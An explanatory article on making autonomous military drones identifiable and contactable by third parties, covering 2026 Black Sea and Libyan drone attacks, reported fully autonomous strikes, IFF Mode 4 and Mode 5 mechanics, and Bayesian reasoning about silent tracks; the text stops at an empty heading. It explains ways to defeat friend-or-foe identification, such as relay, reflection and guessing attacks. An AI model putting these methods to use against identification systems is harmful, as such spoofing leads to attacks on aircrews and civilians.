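# Keeping autonomous military platforms identifiable and reachable by outsiders in wartime

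## What it means for a machine to be identifiable and reachable

Armed forces now fight with large numbers of uncrewed aerial drones, boats, and ground robots, and with loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, in about 400 types, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

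Machines in such numbers are bound to meet *third parties*, meaning anyone other than the platform's own operator and chain of command, including allied units, neutral states, merchant crews, aid organisations and the enemy. A platform is identifiable if a third party can work out what it is and whose it is. It is reachable if a third party can get a message to it, or to the people running it, and can have it stopped. The crew of a warship can do much of this without special equipment. They fly a flag, answer the radio, and notice when they are about to hit a fishing boat. Engineers have to build each of these abilities into an uncrewed vessel, and in wartime there are good reasons to leave them out.

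### Three questions from the bridge

At about 3 a.m. on 6 October 2026, sea and aerial drones struck two merchant ships some 80 miles off the coast of Bulgaria, according to the Associated Press report *Bulgaria's leader says drone attack hits 2 commercial vessels* (Toshkov, 2026). The Togo-flagged *Alfa Watan* sank. The Palau-flagged *Able*, which was carrying wheat, caught fire, and a Bulgarian ferry evacuated all 18 crew members, two of them badly hurt.

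Suppose the officer on watch in a ship like the *Able* had seen a small, fast boat approaching on radar a few minutes earlier. The officer would have wanted to know whose boat it was, whether anyone would answer a call, and who could turn it away. Each of these questions corresponds to a separate function.

*Identity* is the link between a machine and a type, an owner or a responsible state. It can come from hull markings, from a *beacon* (a transmitter that announces identity or position without being queried), or from the coded queries and replies that military forces exchange by radio. Without these, an observer has to infer identity from shape, heat, radar return or behaviour.

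*Two-way contact* means that a message reaches the platform or its operator and an answer comes back. It normally starts with a *hail*, a call to an unknown craft asking it to identify itself, explain itself or change course.

*Abort* is the power to call off a platform after launch. An *abort channel* is a means of ordering the platform to break off, return, disarm or destroy itself. Engineers call the channel *out-of-band* if the order travels by a path independent of the normal control link, so that losing one does not mean losing the other.

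A platform can have any one of these without the other two. On 22 November 2026 uncrewed boats attacked a Russian warship at Benghazi in Libya, and local people photographed one that had apparently broken down. In *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified*, Sutton (2026) recognised the boat in the picture as a variant of a Ukrainian family known as Sargan-3000, Sea Wolf and Sea Baby II, and concluded that Ukraine was almost certainly behind the attack. The boat had only identity, and it was identified too late to help anyone in the harbour. The identification also depended on a malfunction, because a boat that explodes against its target leaves no intact hull to photograph.

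The pilot of a remotely piloted drone can ordinarily abort an attack at any moment, but a person in the drone's path has no way to find out who the pilot is or to call them. Less often, outsiders can contact an operator but can't identify the operator or get the attack stopped. For example, an operator might answer a hail without giving a name or nationality, after releasing a munition that accepts no further commands.

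A machine can also remain identifiable, and its operator reachable, after the operator loses control of it. In June 2026, in connection with a drone explosion at Constanța on the Romanian coast, Ukraine announced that Russian jamming had made it lose control of a naval drone, which then drifted towards Romania. Popescu (2026), in *Constanța drone explosion*, reports the Ukrainian navy's statement that it had passed the necessary information to the Romanian naval authorities. By that account, Romania knew whose drone it was and had somebody to talk to, although neither navy could steer it. The contact was between headquarters and didn't depend on any equipment on the drone. It worked because Ukraine was willing to acknowledge the drone as its own and was on good terms with Romania.

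### Who the outsiders are and what each needs

An **ally** needs to avoid shooting the drone and to avoid being shot by it. Both depend on identity information that is available within seconds and, ideally, unreadable to the enemy. The second need is harder to meet when the drone attacks on its own, because its software must recognise friendly troops, and they must still be able to recognise the drone.

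A **neutral state** needs to know which government is responsible, with enough certainty to act. ("Neutral" here means only that the state is not fighting. Bulgaria and Romania belong to NATO and care about the outcome in Ukraine.) This need is less urgent than an ally's, but the standard of proof is far higher. Russia and Ukraine both denied the attack of 6 October. Three days later, a Bulgarian team searched the burnt-out *Able* for half an hour and found no drone fragments aboard or in the water, according to The Maritime Executive's *Bulgaria Sends Frigate to Search for Evidence in Attack on Vessels* (2026). The defence minister declined to speculate about a culprit. By then, ten of the *Alfa Watan*'s crew were missing, and Syria, which had nine nationals aboard, was asking for an independent investigation.

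After more strikes on shipping, Bulgaria had come to believe by 14 October that Russia was the likely attacker, according to ABC News' *Bulgaria says Russia likely behind Black Sea strikes as rescue operations continue* (2026). Naharnet's *Bulgaria says Russia was likely behind Black Sea drone strikes* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Rumen Radev's argument that one of the ships lost in the later strikes had Ukrainian owners, that Ukraine would hardly attack its own ships and crews, and that the results favoured Russia. "The problem is that we cannot prove it," Radev told parliament. Inferring the attacker from who benefits is reasonable, but it is a weak basis for sanctions, and EU officials had reportedly told Bulgaria that it must do more if it wanted them. Romania went further later in October and blamed Russia outright for an attack on another small cargo ship that left one person dead and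 three missing, as The Maritime Executive's *Romania Blames Russia for Ship Attack Leaving 1 Dead and 3 Missing* (2026) reported.

The victim's identity can be uncertain too. On the day of the Benghazi attack, a naval drone struck a cargo ship off the Libyan coast. First reports said the ship was flying a Maltese flag, which would have involved a member of the European Union. Malta's home affairs minister said it was probably the *Ascalon*, registered in Russia, according to Illum's *Il-UN titlob investigazzjoni wara attakki bid-drones fuq żewġ bastimenti qrib il-Libja*. The United Nations mission in Libya called for an investigation into who was responsible for both attacks.

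**Civil traffic**, meaning merchant crews, fishing boats and airline pilots, needs to avoid collisions. For that, a machine's owner matters much less than its position, its course and whether it will give way. In August 2026 a civilian vessel working near Neptun Deep, a Romanian offshore gas project, came across two drifting drones. Romania's defence ministry asked Ukraine whether the drones were Ukrainian. Ukraine said no, which ruled out one owner, but the minister did not name another. Army divers then blew the drones up, as MarineLink's *Romania Destroys Drones Drifting Near Offshore Gas Project* (2026) reports. This stopped the drones but was not an abort in the sense used here, because it took a trained team, a stationary object and time.

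A **protected or surrendering person** needs the machine, or somebody watching through its camera, to recognize their status. Whose drone it is hardly matters to them at that moment. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on medical staff, civilians, and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. People in these groups usually have no radio, only raised hands, a white cloth or a red cross on a vehicle, so any contact depends on the platform's sensors and whoever or whatever interprets the picture.

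The **adversary** also needs to be kept informed so that it can recognise an accident, because a stray drone that looks like a deliberate strike invites retaliation. The other side may know whose drone hit a hospital but not whether anyone ordered the strike. A denial without evidence carries little weight, since guilty and innocent governments issue the same one. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that drones operating with little or no data link may leave behind no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. A government telling the truth about a malfunction would then also have no record to support its account.

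### What goes missing when the humans do

How identifiable and reachable a platform can be depends on the role people play in operating it. In *remotely piloted* operation, a person steers the machine over a radio or cable link and decides when to strike. In *partly autonomous* operation, software does some of the work, such as navigating without satellite positioning or recognising and following a target, while a person still chooses the target or approves the attack. In *fully autonomous* operation, the machine, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. A weapon that works this way is an *autonomous weapon system*. The US directive, as quoted by CSIS, defines the category in nearly the same terms, as a system that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". States negotiating in Geneva have not agreed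 on a definition.

Taking the crew off a vessel removes the lookout, the radio operator, anyone who could interpret an unexpected gesture, and people who would swerve because they feared a collision themselves. Remote piloting restores some of this at a distance. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical strike by a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its onboard camera: a pilot for each drone in the package, someone watching the sensor feeds, a payload engineer, and a commander who decides whether to engage. None of them is assigned to answer outsiders, but if a message did reach one of them, it could change what happens next.

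Once the link is lost or the software has taken over, a third party's message reaches only a program, and it has an effect only if a designer foresaw that kind of message. The last human decision was made before or during the flight, on the facts then available, so it could not take account of a white flag raised ten minutes later. The link may also fail on a drone that has no autonomy to replace it. CSIS remarks that most of today's drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when cut off from their operators, which is roughly what Ukraine described off Constanța.

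A soldier or sailor watching a drone approach cannot tell which of these modes it is in. The same drone can fly out under a pilot's control and finish the flight under its own software.

CSIS argues that the legal definition should cover the software that gathers sensor reports and assigns targets to many platforms at once, as well as the munition itself. If that software selects the targets, ordering one drone to turn back may do little to stop the attack, because the software can send another drone at the same target.

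### Attacks reported without a human in the loop

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian military investigators examined the wreckage of this and other drones and believe they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report that draws on *The New York Times*. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has caused with no human in the loop. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer, which the company does not sell in Russia but resellers do supply. The investigators belong to one of the warring parties, but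 their conclusion rests on recovered hardware, which the other reported case lacks.

That case is an older Ukrainian test, which apparently took place in mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, said in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Chasiv Yar, cut their communications link, and switched to what he called "Terminator mode". In that mode the onboard software was to find and attack any target within a set area, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). Piloted drones sent afterwards to inspect the area found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the developers concluded that the quadcopters had killed them. On this account nobody watched the attack itself. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it fields no such weapons. InternetUA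 notes that drones told to attack anything in an area could attack friendly troops or civilians there.

Experts disagree about how far autonomy has gone, and CSIS contradicts itself. It states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", but some pages later it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The disagreement is partly due to CSIS's demanding definition of end-to-end autonomy, which requires a machine to receive a goal and then plan its route, navigate, find the target and choose how to strike it. The Zaporizhzhia finding concerns only the final choice of target. For a bystander, this lesser degree of autonomy matters most, because no human is there to notice the bystander when a drone picks its final target by itself.

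### Why militaries prefer silence

Each of the three functions has a military disadvantage. A beacon that shows a merchant ship where a naval drone is also shows the enemy's gunners. The drone could broadcast its identity in a code that only friendly forces can read, but then the neutral crew would learn nothing from it. Answering a hail means transmitting, which reveals the drone's direction to anyone listening. An enemy could also use a line open to strangers to send a false distress call or fake a surrender. The abort function carries the greatest risk, because an enemy who learned to forge the order that makes a weapon turn round or destroy itself could disarm a whole fleet.

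Forces practise *emission control*, the deliberate limiting of radio and radar transmissions to avoid detection. Autonomy makes this much easier to maintain. A piloted drone must stay connected to its pilot, and CSIS calls that link the critical weakness of today's systems. The quadcopters in the reported Ukrainian test deliberately cut their links. This leaves no link for an enemy to jam, but also none that a third party could use to contact the drone.

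The need to hide from the enemy explains only part of the silence. By the time Bulgarian sailors were searching the *Able* for fragments, the attack was over and gunners were no longer a threat to the drones. Staying anonymous then protected the attacker only from Bulgaria, from Syria's demand for an investigation, and from the sanctions that proof might have brought.

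## How friend-or-foe identification works and what a missing reply proves

Armed forces have long used *identification friend or foe* (IFF) to let a craft identify itself to its own side without announcing itself to everybody. An *interrogator* sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly craft's *transponder*, a radio that responds automatically to valid signals, sends back the correct coded reply. Missile batteries, fighters and warships carry interrogators, and their crews consider the reply, or the lack of one, before they fire.

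Radar created the need for identification friend or foe (IFF). At the start of the Second World War, Britain's Chain Home stations could detect aircraft some 160 kilometres away but could not tell British ones from German ones, according to European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022). The Royal Air Force gave its aircraft a device that picked up the radar pulse and sent back a coded reply. German pilots used a cruder method, rolling their fighters on a radio signal to change the echo on German radar screens. British airmen noticed that German fighters sometimes all rolled at once for no apparent reason, and British listeners later intercepted the signal that always came just before. In *Overview of Secondary Surveillance Radar (SSR) and Identification Friend/Foe (IFF) Systems*, Messina, the chief engineer of the IFF equipment maker Telephonics, regards this as the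 first attempt at electronic IFF because it already had a challenge and a specific response. It was also easy to copy, since any pilot who heard the signal could roll too.

Jets and missiles made it impractical to identify aircraft by eye, so air forces tried having each aircraft transmit a serial number or a code of the day. The computer-security researcher Ross Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, calls that method "wide open to spoofing", and air forces turned to cryptography instead.

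### One exchange, step by step

The Mark XII, which dates from the 1960s, was NATO's first widely used cryptographic identification system. Its encrypted question and answer is called Mode 4. Other modes in the same equipment send unencrypted details, such as an aircraft's number or altitude.

A warship's radar can detect an aircraft 50 nautical miles away by sending out pulses and timing the echoes. Successive echoes make up a *track*, a moving point with a position, course and speed, but nothing in the track shows whose aircraft it is.

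The ship's interrogator then transmits a challenge on 1030 megahertz through a directional antenna. The antenna leaks some power sideways, so the interrogator also sends a comparison pulse over a wide angle. A transponder that receives the comparison pulse too strongly must be outside the main beam, so it does not reply.

The challenge is an encrypted 32-bit number, and the interrogator generates a new one every time, typically 250 times a second. The US patent *Secure I/P* describes a decoder in the aircraft that passes the challenge to a cryptographic computer. This computer holds the same secret key as the one on the ship. If the challenge is valid, the computer uses it and the key to calculate a delay, after which the transponder sends three short pulses on 1090 megahertz. The answer is the length of this delay, which puts the pulses in one of 16 possible time positions, as *Secure I/P*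 confirms. Working out the right position for a given challenge requires the key. Anderson gives the length of the reply as four bits, which is equivalent because four bits have 16 possible values.

Cryptographers write the challenge as N and the reply as {N}K, meaning N encrypted under the key K. The ship's computer has both N and K, so it can calculate the correct reply and compare it with the one it receives. An enemy who recorded this morning's replies can't reuse them this afternoon, because the challenges are different.

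The interrogator also measures range by timing the reply and subtracting the transponder's own delay. A radio signal takes 12.36 microseconds to travel one nautical mile and back, so the remaining time should be about 618 microseconds for a reply from 50 nautical miles away. The antenna's direction gives the bearing. If range and bearing both match the radar track, the system attaches the reply to that track.

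Replies in the Mark XII are only four bits long, because a longer exchange would have slowed the radar's pulse rate and made the radar less accurate. One correct reply could therefore be luck, so the system sends a series of 12 to 20 challenges. At 250 challenges a second, this takes less than a tenth of a second. In the original equipment, each reply appeared as a mark on a screen, displaced from the centre by the difference between the expected answer and the actual one. A friend's replies clustered near the centre and lit it up, while a foe produced scattered marks or none.

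A correct Mode 4 reply identifies an aircraft as friendly but does not show which aircraft it is. Identifying the specific aircraft requires a second reply in Mode 2, which uses a different code for each aircraft.

### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a successor in 1995, and NATO ratified *Mode 5* as its standard in 2002. Equipment with Mode 5 is called Mark XIIA. Mode 5 changed the keys, the radio signal and the contents of the reply.

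The code changed once a day under Mode 4, but it changes every few seconds under Mode 5, according to the time of day. The interrogator and transponder must hold matching keys and agree on the time, and Messina lists both as requirements for every kind of Mode 5 reply. A captured key is now useful for less time, but an aircraft with the right key and a bad clock may fail to answer.

The radio signal uses *spread spectrum*. The transmitter combines the message with a much faster pseudorandom sequence, which spreads it across a wide band of frequencies. A receiver that knows the sequence can recover the signal, but others may find it hard to distinguish from noise. Engineers measure the benefit as *process gain*, the bandwidth of the spread signal divided by that of the original. In Anderson's example, spreading a message of 100 bits a second over 10 megahertz gives a gain of 100,000.

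The gain in Mode 5 is much smaller. Messina calls it modest and says it roughly doubles the range of Mode 4. A one-way radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so doubling the range corresponds to a gain of about a factor of four. By that estimate, an enemy needs about four times as much power to jam Mode 5 as Mode 4, which is only an inconvenience.

At Level 1, the basic question and answer, a Mode 5 reply can include one of about 16,000 platform numbers and one of 2,048 codes for national origin. The transponder waits a random time before replying, so that answers from two aircraft flying close together are less likely to overlap. At Level 2, the transponder adds a position from satellite or inertial navigation, to within 250 feet horizontally and 50 feet in altitude. It can send this report when an interrogator requests it or broadcast it unprompted at intervals. When it broadcasts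 unprompted, Mode 5 works as an encrypted beacon that only allies with the keys can read.

Mode 5 also has a *lethal interrogation*, a last challenge that a shooter sends just before releasing a weapon. A friendly transponder answers it even when its operator has put it on standby. The US Navy told FlightGlobal that this allows a friendly platform to operate under emission control. This is a sensible compromise for a craft that has to stay quiet, because the craft transmits only when its own side is about to shoot at it.

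The US National Security Agency, the Joint Chiefs and NATO required the change from Mode 4 to Mode 5 by 30 June 2020 (Aviation Today, 2019), and NATO decertified Mode 4 on that date. The two modes are incompatible, so every platform needed new equipment. In 2022 NATO told European Security & Defence that it would be "premature" to say when all its members would have finished. India and South Africa were still using Mode 4. A friendly aircraft that answers only Mode 4 will not reply to a Mode 5 interrogator.

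### The odds of guessing a reply

An enemy without the key could simply guess. For one Mode 4 challenge the chance of picking the right delay is 1 in 16, or 6.25 percent. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting k in a row right is

(1/16)^k

This is 1 in 256 for two challenges, 1 in 65,536 for four, and about 1 in 281 trillion for a full series of 12.

That last figure overstates the system's security, because no operator can insist on a perfect score. Friends also miss some challenges for reasons unrelated to the key, so the interrogator has to accept a track that gets enough of them right. Somebody guessing at random has a 54 percent chance of getting at least one of 12 right, so a single correct answer is almost no evidence that a track is friendly. If the rule requires at least six correct answers out of 12, the guesser's chance of passing falls to about 1 in 25,000, which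 is the sum of the binomial probabilities for six to 12 successes at 1/16 each.

At those odds, a lone bomber has almost no chance of passing by guesswork, but if an enemy sends 1,000 cheap drones that all guess, the chance that at least one passes is about 4 percent. That drone would then have to pass the next series of challenges too. An enemy might instead send pulses at all 16 delays at once, which would always include the right one, so equipment that evaluates replies has to treat many extra pulses as jamming. Mode 5 replies carry more security bits than Mode 4 replies, which makes them harder to guess.

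Guessing is therefore a minor worry. An enemy has a better option, which is to get the right answer from somebody who knows it.

### Relaying the question to a real friend

*Protocols*, by Anderson, tells a story he heard from a South African Air Force officer. In the late 1980s South Africa was fighting Angolan forces and their Cuban allies in northern Namibia and southern Angola. Several Cuban MiG fighters loitered in southern Angola, just north of the South African air defences, until a flight of South African Impala bombers went to attack a target in Angola. The MiGs then turned and flew openly into the defended area.

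South African radars challenged the MiGs, which relayed the challenges to Angolan air defence batteries. The batteries transmitted them at one of the South African bombers. They looked like valid challenges from the bomber's own side, so its transponder answered. The Angolans sent the answer back to the MiGs, which retransmitted it, and the defenders let them through. The MiGs bombed a South African camp and killed a number of conscripts.

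Anderson called this the "MIG-in-the-middle" attack. After he published the story, a former officer of South Africa's communications security agency disputed the details, saying that South African IFF equipment did not yet use cryptography at the time and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. If the equipment was off, the bomber could not have answered the relayed challenge, and the story can't have happened as told. Anderson now presents it as folklore that illustrates a real technique, and says others have told him of similar tricks in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East.

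The case for taking relays seriously doesn't depend on Angola, because car thieves use the same method on keyless cars. One thief holds a relay near the front door of a house, another relay sits beside the car, and the key inside the house unlocks the car from far beyond its normal range. Even a perfect cipher doesn't prevent either attack, because the attacker never needs to know what the messages mean. Authentication alone also cannot stop an attacker from receiving a genuine radio navigation signal and rebroadcasting it somewhere else, as Bretheim points out in *Cryptographic Authentication of Navigation Protocols*.

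A correct reply proves that somebody with the key is within a certain distance. In Anderson's example, the reply arrives within 20 milliseconds. Light travels a little under 3,730 miles in that time, so allowing for the trip out and back, somebody with the key is within about 2,000 miles. To conclude that the aircraft on the radar screen holds the key, the operator needs further assumptions, including that all copies of the key are in trustworthy equipment and that the reply did not come from the operator's own side.

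That last assumption can fail if every fighter in a formation can both challenge and reply. An enemy bomber challenged by one fighter can relay the challenge to that fighter's wingman, get a correct answer and send it back. Cryptographers call this a *reflection attack*. One remedy is to include the replying craft's name in the encrypted answer, so that {B,N}K can come only from craft B and the challenging fighter can recognize an answer that came from its wingman.

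The Mark XII relies on direction and timing to guard against relays. The challenge goes out in a narrow beam, so an enemy has to be inside the beam to pick it up. Relaying the challenge also delays the reply, which makes it appear to come from farther away. If the MiG passes the challenge to a bomber 50 nautical miles away from it and waits for the answer, the radar places the reply 50 nautical miles behind the MiG, and the defender can see that this doesn't match the radar echo. The mismatch would be much smaller if the transponder were very close to the intruder, so the defence works best against long relays like those in Anderson's story.

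Mode 5 offers another check. *Mark XIIa Mode 5 IFF*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, suggests that a reply whose encoded position disagrees with the radar fix is probably an echo or a replay. The post's account of the design is partly guesswork, but the check is a natural one. However, it could make a real friend look like an impostor, because the position normally comes from satellite navigation, which an enemy can falsify.

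### Why a friend may not answer

The operator gets a reply only if the challenge arrives intact, the transponder is working and has current keys, and the reply makes it back. If any of these conditions fails, the operator can't tell from the missing reply whether the aircraft is a friend or one that never had the key.

An enemy can jam 1030 megahertz, so the aircraft doesn't receive the question, or 1090 megahertz, so the ship doesn't receive the answer. Civil air traffic control can also interfere, because it uses the same two frequencies. FlightGlobal lists this interference among the Mark XII's limitations, along with short range, garble and fading.

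*Garble* happens when replies overlap. An ordinary unencrypted reply lasts 20.3 microseconds, equivalent to about 1.6 nautical miles of range. If two aircraft in the same beam differ by less than that in their distance from the radar, their replies will partly overlap, and the receiver may be unable to tell which pulses came from which aircraft. Replies from aircraft in close formation routinely overlap in this way. Interrogators also pick up replies triggered by other interrogators, and this problem worsens as the number of interrogators in an area grows.

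Messina ranks *multipath* among the largest causes of poor performance. This happens when a signal reaches the antenna both directly and after bouncing off the sea or a building. If the two copies arrive out of step, they cancel each other, and a working transponder briefly goes undetected. The aircraft's body can also block the signal, so Mode 5 installations need one antenna on top and another underneath.

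Identification depends on people handling cryptographic keys correctly as well as on the equipment. Guidance from the US agency that handles arms sales to allies explains that every interrogator and transponder has its own cryptographic device (DSCA, 2011). Someone has to load each device with the right key for the right period. Foreign buyers of Mode 4 equipment got their keys through military accounts that drew on a US controlling authority, so an ally's ability to identify itself depended on paperwork in another country. An aircraft that takes off with an expired key will not answer interrogations for the whole flight, and its crew may not know.

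A craft may also fail to reply because its transponder is broken. A faulty transponder received part of the blame when a US Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003. Crews sometimes turn their transponders off because the enemy can home on them. Many craft have no military transponder at all, including airliners, aid flights, most neutral aircraft and many small drones.

A civil aircraft can still answer in the unencrypted modes it shares with the military. This helps to sort out ordinary traffic, but it is weak protection against deception, because the code is just a number that the crew enters by hand, and a hostile crew can enter one too.

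### What silence is worth

How likely is it that a silent track is friendly? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(friend | no reply) = P(no reply | friend) × P(friend) / P(no reply)

The vertical bar means "given". The denominator covers everybody who fails to reply, friends and foes together:

P(no reply) = P(no reply | friend) × P(friend) + P(no reply | foe) × P(foe)

Suppose that 90 percent of the tracks in an area are friendly, that friends reply 95 percent of the time, and that foes never reply. Of 1,000 tracks, 45 of the 900 friends and all 100 foes would be silent. An operator who fired at every silent track would therefore be firing at a friend in 45 of 145 cases, or 31 percent of the time.

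If jamming or bad keys cut the reply rate to 60 percent, 360 friends are silent and the share of silent tracks that are friends rises to 78 percent. If instead half of all tracks are hostile and the reply rate is back at 95 percent, that share falls to about 5 percent.

| Tracks that are friendly | Friends that reply | Chance that a silent track is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 31% |
| 90% | 60% | 78% |
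| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 60% | 29% |

A missing reply is stronger evidence of an enemy when more of the aircraft in the sky are hostile. Early in a war, when enemy aircraft are arriving in large numbers, it is a serious warning. Once one side controls the air, nearly everything its radars detect belongs to it, so a missing reply is more likely than before to come from a fault on a friendly aircraft.

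Silence is still evidence that a contact is a foe. Under the first set of assumptions, the odds start at nine to one in favour of a friend. A friend is silent 5 percent of the time and a foe always, so silence divides those odds by 20, leaving 0.45 to one, or a 31 percent chance of a friend, as before. At a reply rate of 60 percent, silence divides the odds by only 2.5. In general the divisor is 1/(1 − r), where r is the share of friends that reply. Jamming therefore helps an enemy even if it never produces a false reply, because it lowers r, which makes silence less informative and leaves the defender less able to tell friend from foe.

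A valid reply is far stronger evidence. Suppose enemy platforms relay or guess a valid reply 5 percent of the time, which is a generous allowance. With 900 friends and 100 foes, the operator gets 855 genuine replies and five false ones, so a replying track is friendly with a probability of 99.4 percent. With equal numbers of friends and foes, the probability is 95 percent. A reply becomes much weaker evidence only if friends are rare. With 100 friends and 900 foes, there would be 95 genuine replies and 45 false ones, so about one replying track in three would be hostile.

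The calculation so far leaves out neutrals, which Anderson lists among the unsolved problems of IFF design. If the 1,000 tracks were 600 friends, 300 neutrals without military transponders, and 100 foes, and 95 percent of the friends replied, the silent tracks would be 30 friends, all 300 neutrals, and all 100 foes. Only 23 percent of those 430 tracks would be hostile. A crew or a weapon's software that treated silence as proof of hostility would attack 330 craft that were not enemies along with the 100 that were. Better transponders on friendly craft would hardly change this, because even if every friend replied, three-quarters of the silent tracks would be neutral.

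Repeating the challenge is of limited help because some causes of a missed reply persist. Garble may clear up by the next series of challenges, but an expired key will still prevent a reply. If every miss were independent, three unanswered challenges in a row would reduce the chance that the track is friendly from 31 percent to about 0.1 percent. But if 3 percent of friends have a lasting fault and the remaining misses are momentary, 27 of 900 friends will stay silent however often the ship challenges them. With 100 foes also silent, the chance that a persistently silent track is friendly never drops below 21 percent.

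### What the published tests of Mode 5 found

All of this depends on r, the share of friends that reply under wartime conditions. Public test reports on Mode 5 describe improvement over time but don't give a value for r.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) described early problems with Mode 5 in *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*. The US Navy had planned a full operational test for July 2009 but held a more limited assessment because the Air Force's F-15 fighters were not ready. Testers saw false targets, tracks that swapped identities, and several incompatibilities with Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's destroyers. Reliability fell below the required threshold. A swapped identity is arguably worse than a missing one because it can label a hostile aircraft as friendly.

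NAVAIR's *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone* reports a better result for the Navy in 2012, when operational testing found the system "Effective and Suitable" and the decision to begin full-rate production followed. NAVAIR is the Navy command that buys the equipment, so it had an interest in reporting success, but the finding came from a formal test.

A larger exercise off the US East Coast in June 2013 tested transponders and interrogators from different manufacturers together. US and allied aircraft flew 272 of the 294 planned sorties. According to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, Mode 5 worked between F-15 and F-16 fighters, several types of helicopter, Navy patrol and early-warning aircraft, and the Army's Sentinel radar. Only Patriot and Aegis, which both fire missiles at aircraft, had problems. Neither could make full use of the lethal interrogation, which is meant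 to prevent firing on a friend. The details are in a classified assessment.

Two smaller findings show that a shooter can lack an identification even if the cryptography and radios work perfectly. Aegis could not join the exercise at first because the published instructions for starting up its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Some command aircraft and control posts correctly identified a friend but could not pass this on over Link 16, the data network that NATO forces share, because they had different versions of the message standard.

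Messina's slides give a probability of identification above 99 percent. This is the manufacturer's figure for receiving Level 2 position reports, so it assumes a transponder that is already broadcasting. It excludes aircraft with the wrong key, a dead transponder or a crew under orders to stay silent. If 90 percent of tracks are friendly, using 99 percent as r in Bayes' rule gives an 8 percent chance that a silent track is a friend. The true chance in a jammed and crowded sky might be several times higher.

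### Evidence that needs no transponder

If a track does not reply, the defender can try *non-cooperative identification*, which means working out what an object is from its radar return, heat, shape, radio emissions or behaviour, without relying on a reply. Unlike IFF, this can produce positive evidence that the object is hostile or that it is a harmless airliner.

The simplest radar measurement is the *radar cross-section*, which expresses how strongly an object reflects radar as an equivalent area. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues, 2022) lists a measured cross-section of about 0.01 square metres at 25 gigahertz for a small quadcopter, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro. An airliner's is much larger. An object's cross-section depends on its shape and material, the radar's frequency and polarisation, and the angle of view, so the same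 aircraft can look large from the side and small from the front.

Movement adds more. An object approaching the radar raises the frequency of the echo by

f = 2v cos α / λ

where v is its speed, α the angle between its course and the line to the radar, and λ the wavelength. A drone flying at 20 metres a second straight towards a 15-gigahertz radar, whose wavelength is 2 centimetres, shifts the echo by 2,000 hertz. If it flies across the line of sight, the shift is zero. Moving parts leave their own traces. Anderson mentions that some radars can pick out the modulation from the turbine blades of a jet engine, which can help to show what kind of aircraft it is.

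In one laboratory study that Khawaja and colleagues describe, researchers measured six types of drone at two frequencies in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb stray reflections, and compared 15 classification algorithms on the results. A battlefield has trees, buildings, vehicles and birds, and small drones are similar to birds in size, altitude and speed. Good results in the chamber show that the drone types differ, but not that a gunner could rely on those differences.

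Even a perfect classifier identifies only an aircraft's type, and opposing forces may fly the same type. According to the survey, the purpose of a drone's flight is also sometimes hard to establish. A radio control signal may lead back to the operator, but a drone that flies without a radio link leaves no such signal to trace. An enemy can also fake evidence. Anderson writes that computers are now powerful enough to generate realistic false radar returns.

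Within those limits, a second source of evidence can still be very useful. A radar classifier might label 80 percent of foes as "hostile type" and wrongly do the same for 10 percent of friends. If its errors are unrelated to the transponder, it will flag 80 of the 100 silent foes and between four and five of the 45 silent friends. The chance that a silent track is friendly then falls from 31 percent to about 5 percent if the classifier flags it.

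A crew that fires only when both tests point to an enemy will spare about 40 of the 45 silent friends, but it will also let 20 of the 100 foes through. Anderson describes this as a general tradeoff in combining two alarms. Acting when either one goes off produces more false alarms, while acting only when both do makes it easier for an enemy to slip past by defeating one of them. The choice isn't only an engineering one, because it depends on how many friendly or neutral deaths a commander will accept to stop an attack.

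The 5 percent figure also assumes that the two tests fail independently, which they often don't. The same hill, reflections off the sea or jammer can spoil both the transponder's reply and the radar picture. Suppose that, for such reasons, the classifier wrongly flags half of the silent friends, though it still flags only 10 percent of friends overall. Then 22 or 23 silent friends are flagged along with the same 80 foes, so the chance that a silent, flagged track is friendly is 22 percent, not the 5 percent an operator would get by multiplying the two error rates as though they were independent.

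Behaviour has the same weakness. A friendly aircraft returning with battle damage may not answer the interrogator, may be outside the corridor for returning aircraft, and may not respond to radio calls. These look like three separate signs that it is hostile, but a single electrical failure could cause all of them. An uncrewed aircraft can look hostile without being damaged. If jamming cuts its control link and corrupts its satellite navigation, it may leave its route and report a position that contradicts the radar, and no pilot can explain why.

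## Friendly-fire losses and what failed in each

Forces that don't identify themselves can be attacked by their own side or allies by mistake, which is called *fratricide*, or friendly fire. The most familiar figure for it comes from the 1991 Gulf War. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, attributes 35 of the 148 American battle deaths in that war, or 24 percent, to friendly fire. (One table in the study lists 146 deaths, which gives the same percentage.) Friendly fire also accounted for 72 of the 467 Americans wounded, or 15 percent.

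### How common friendly fire is

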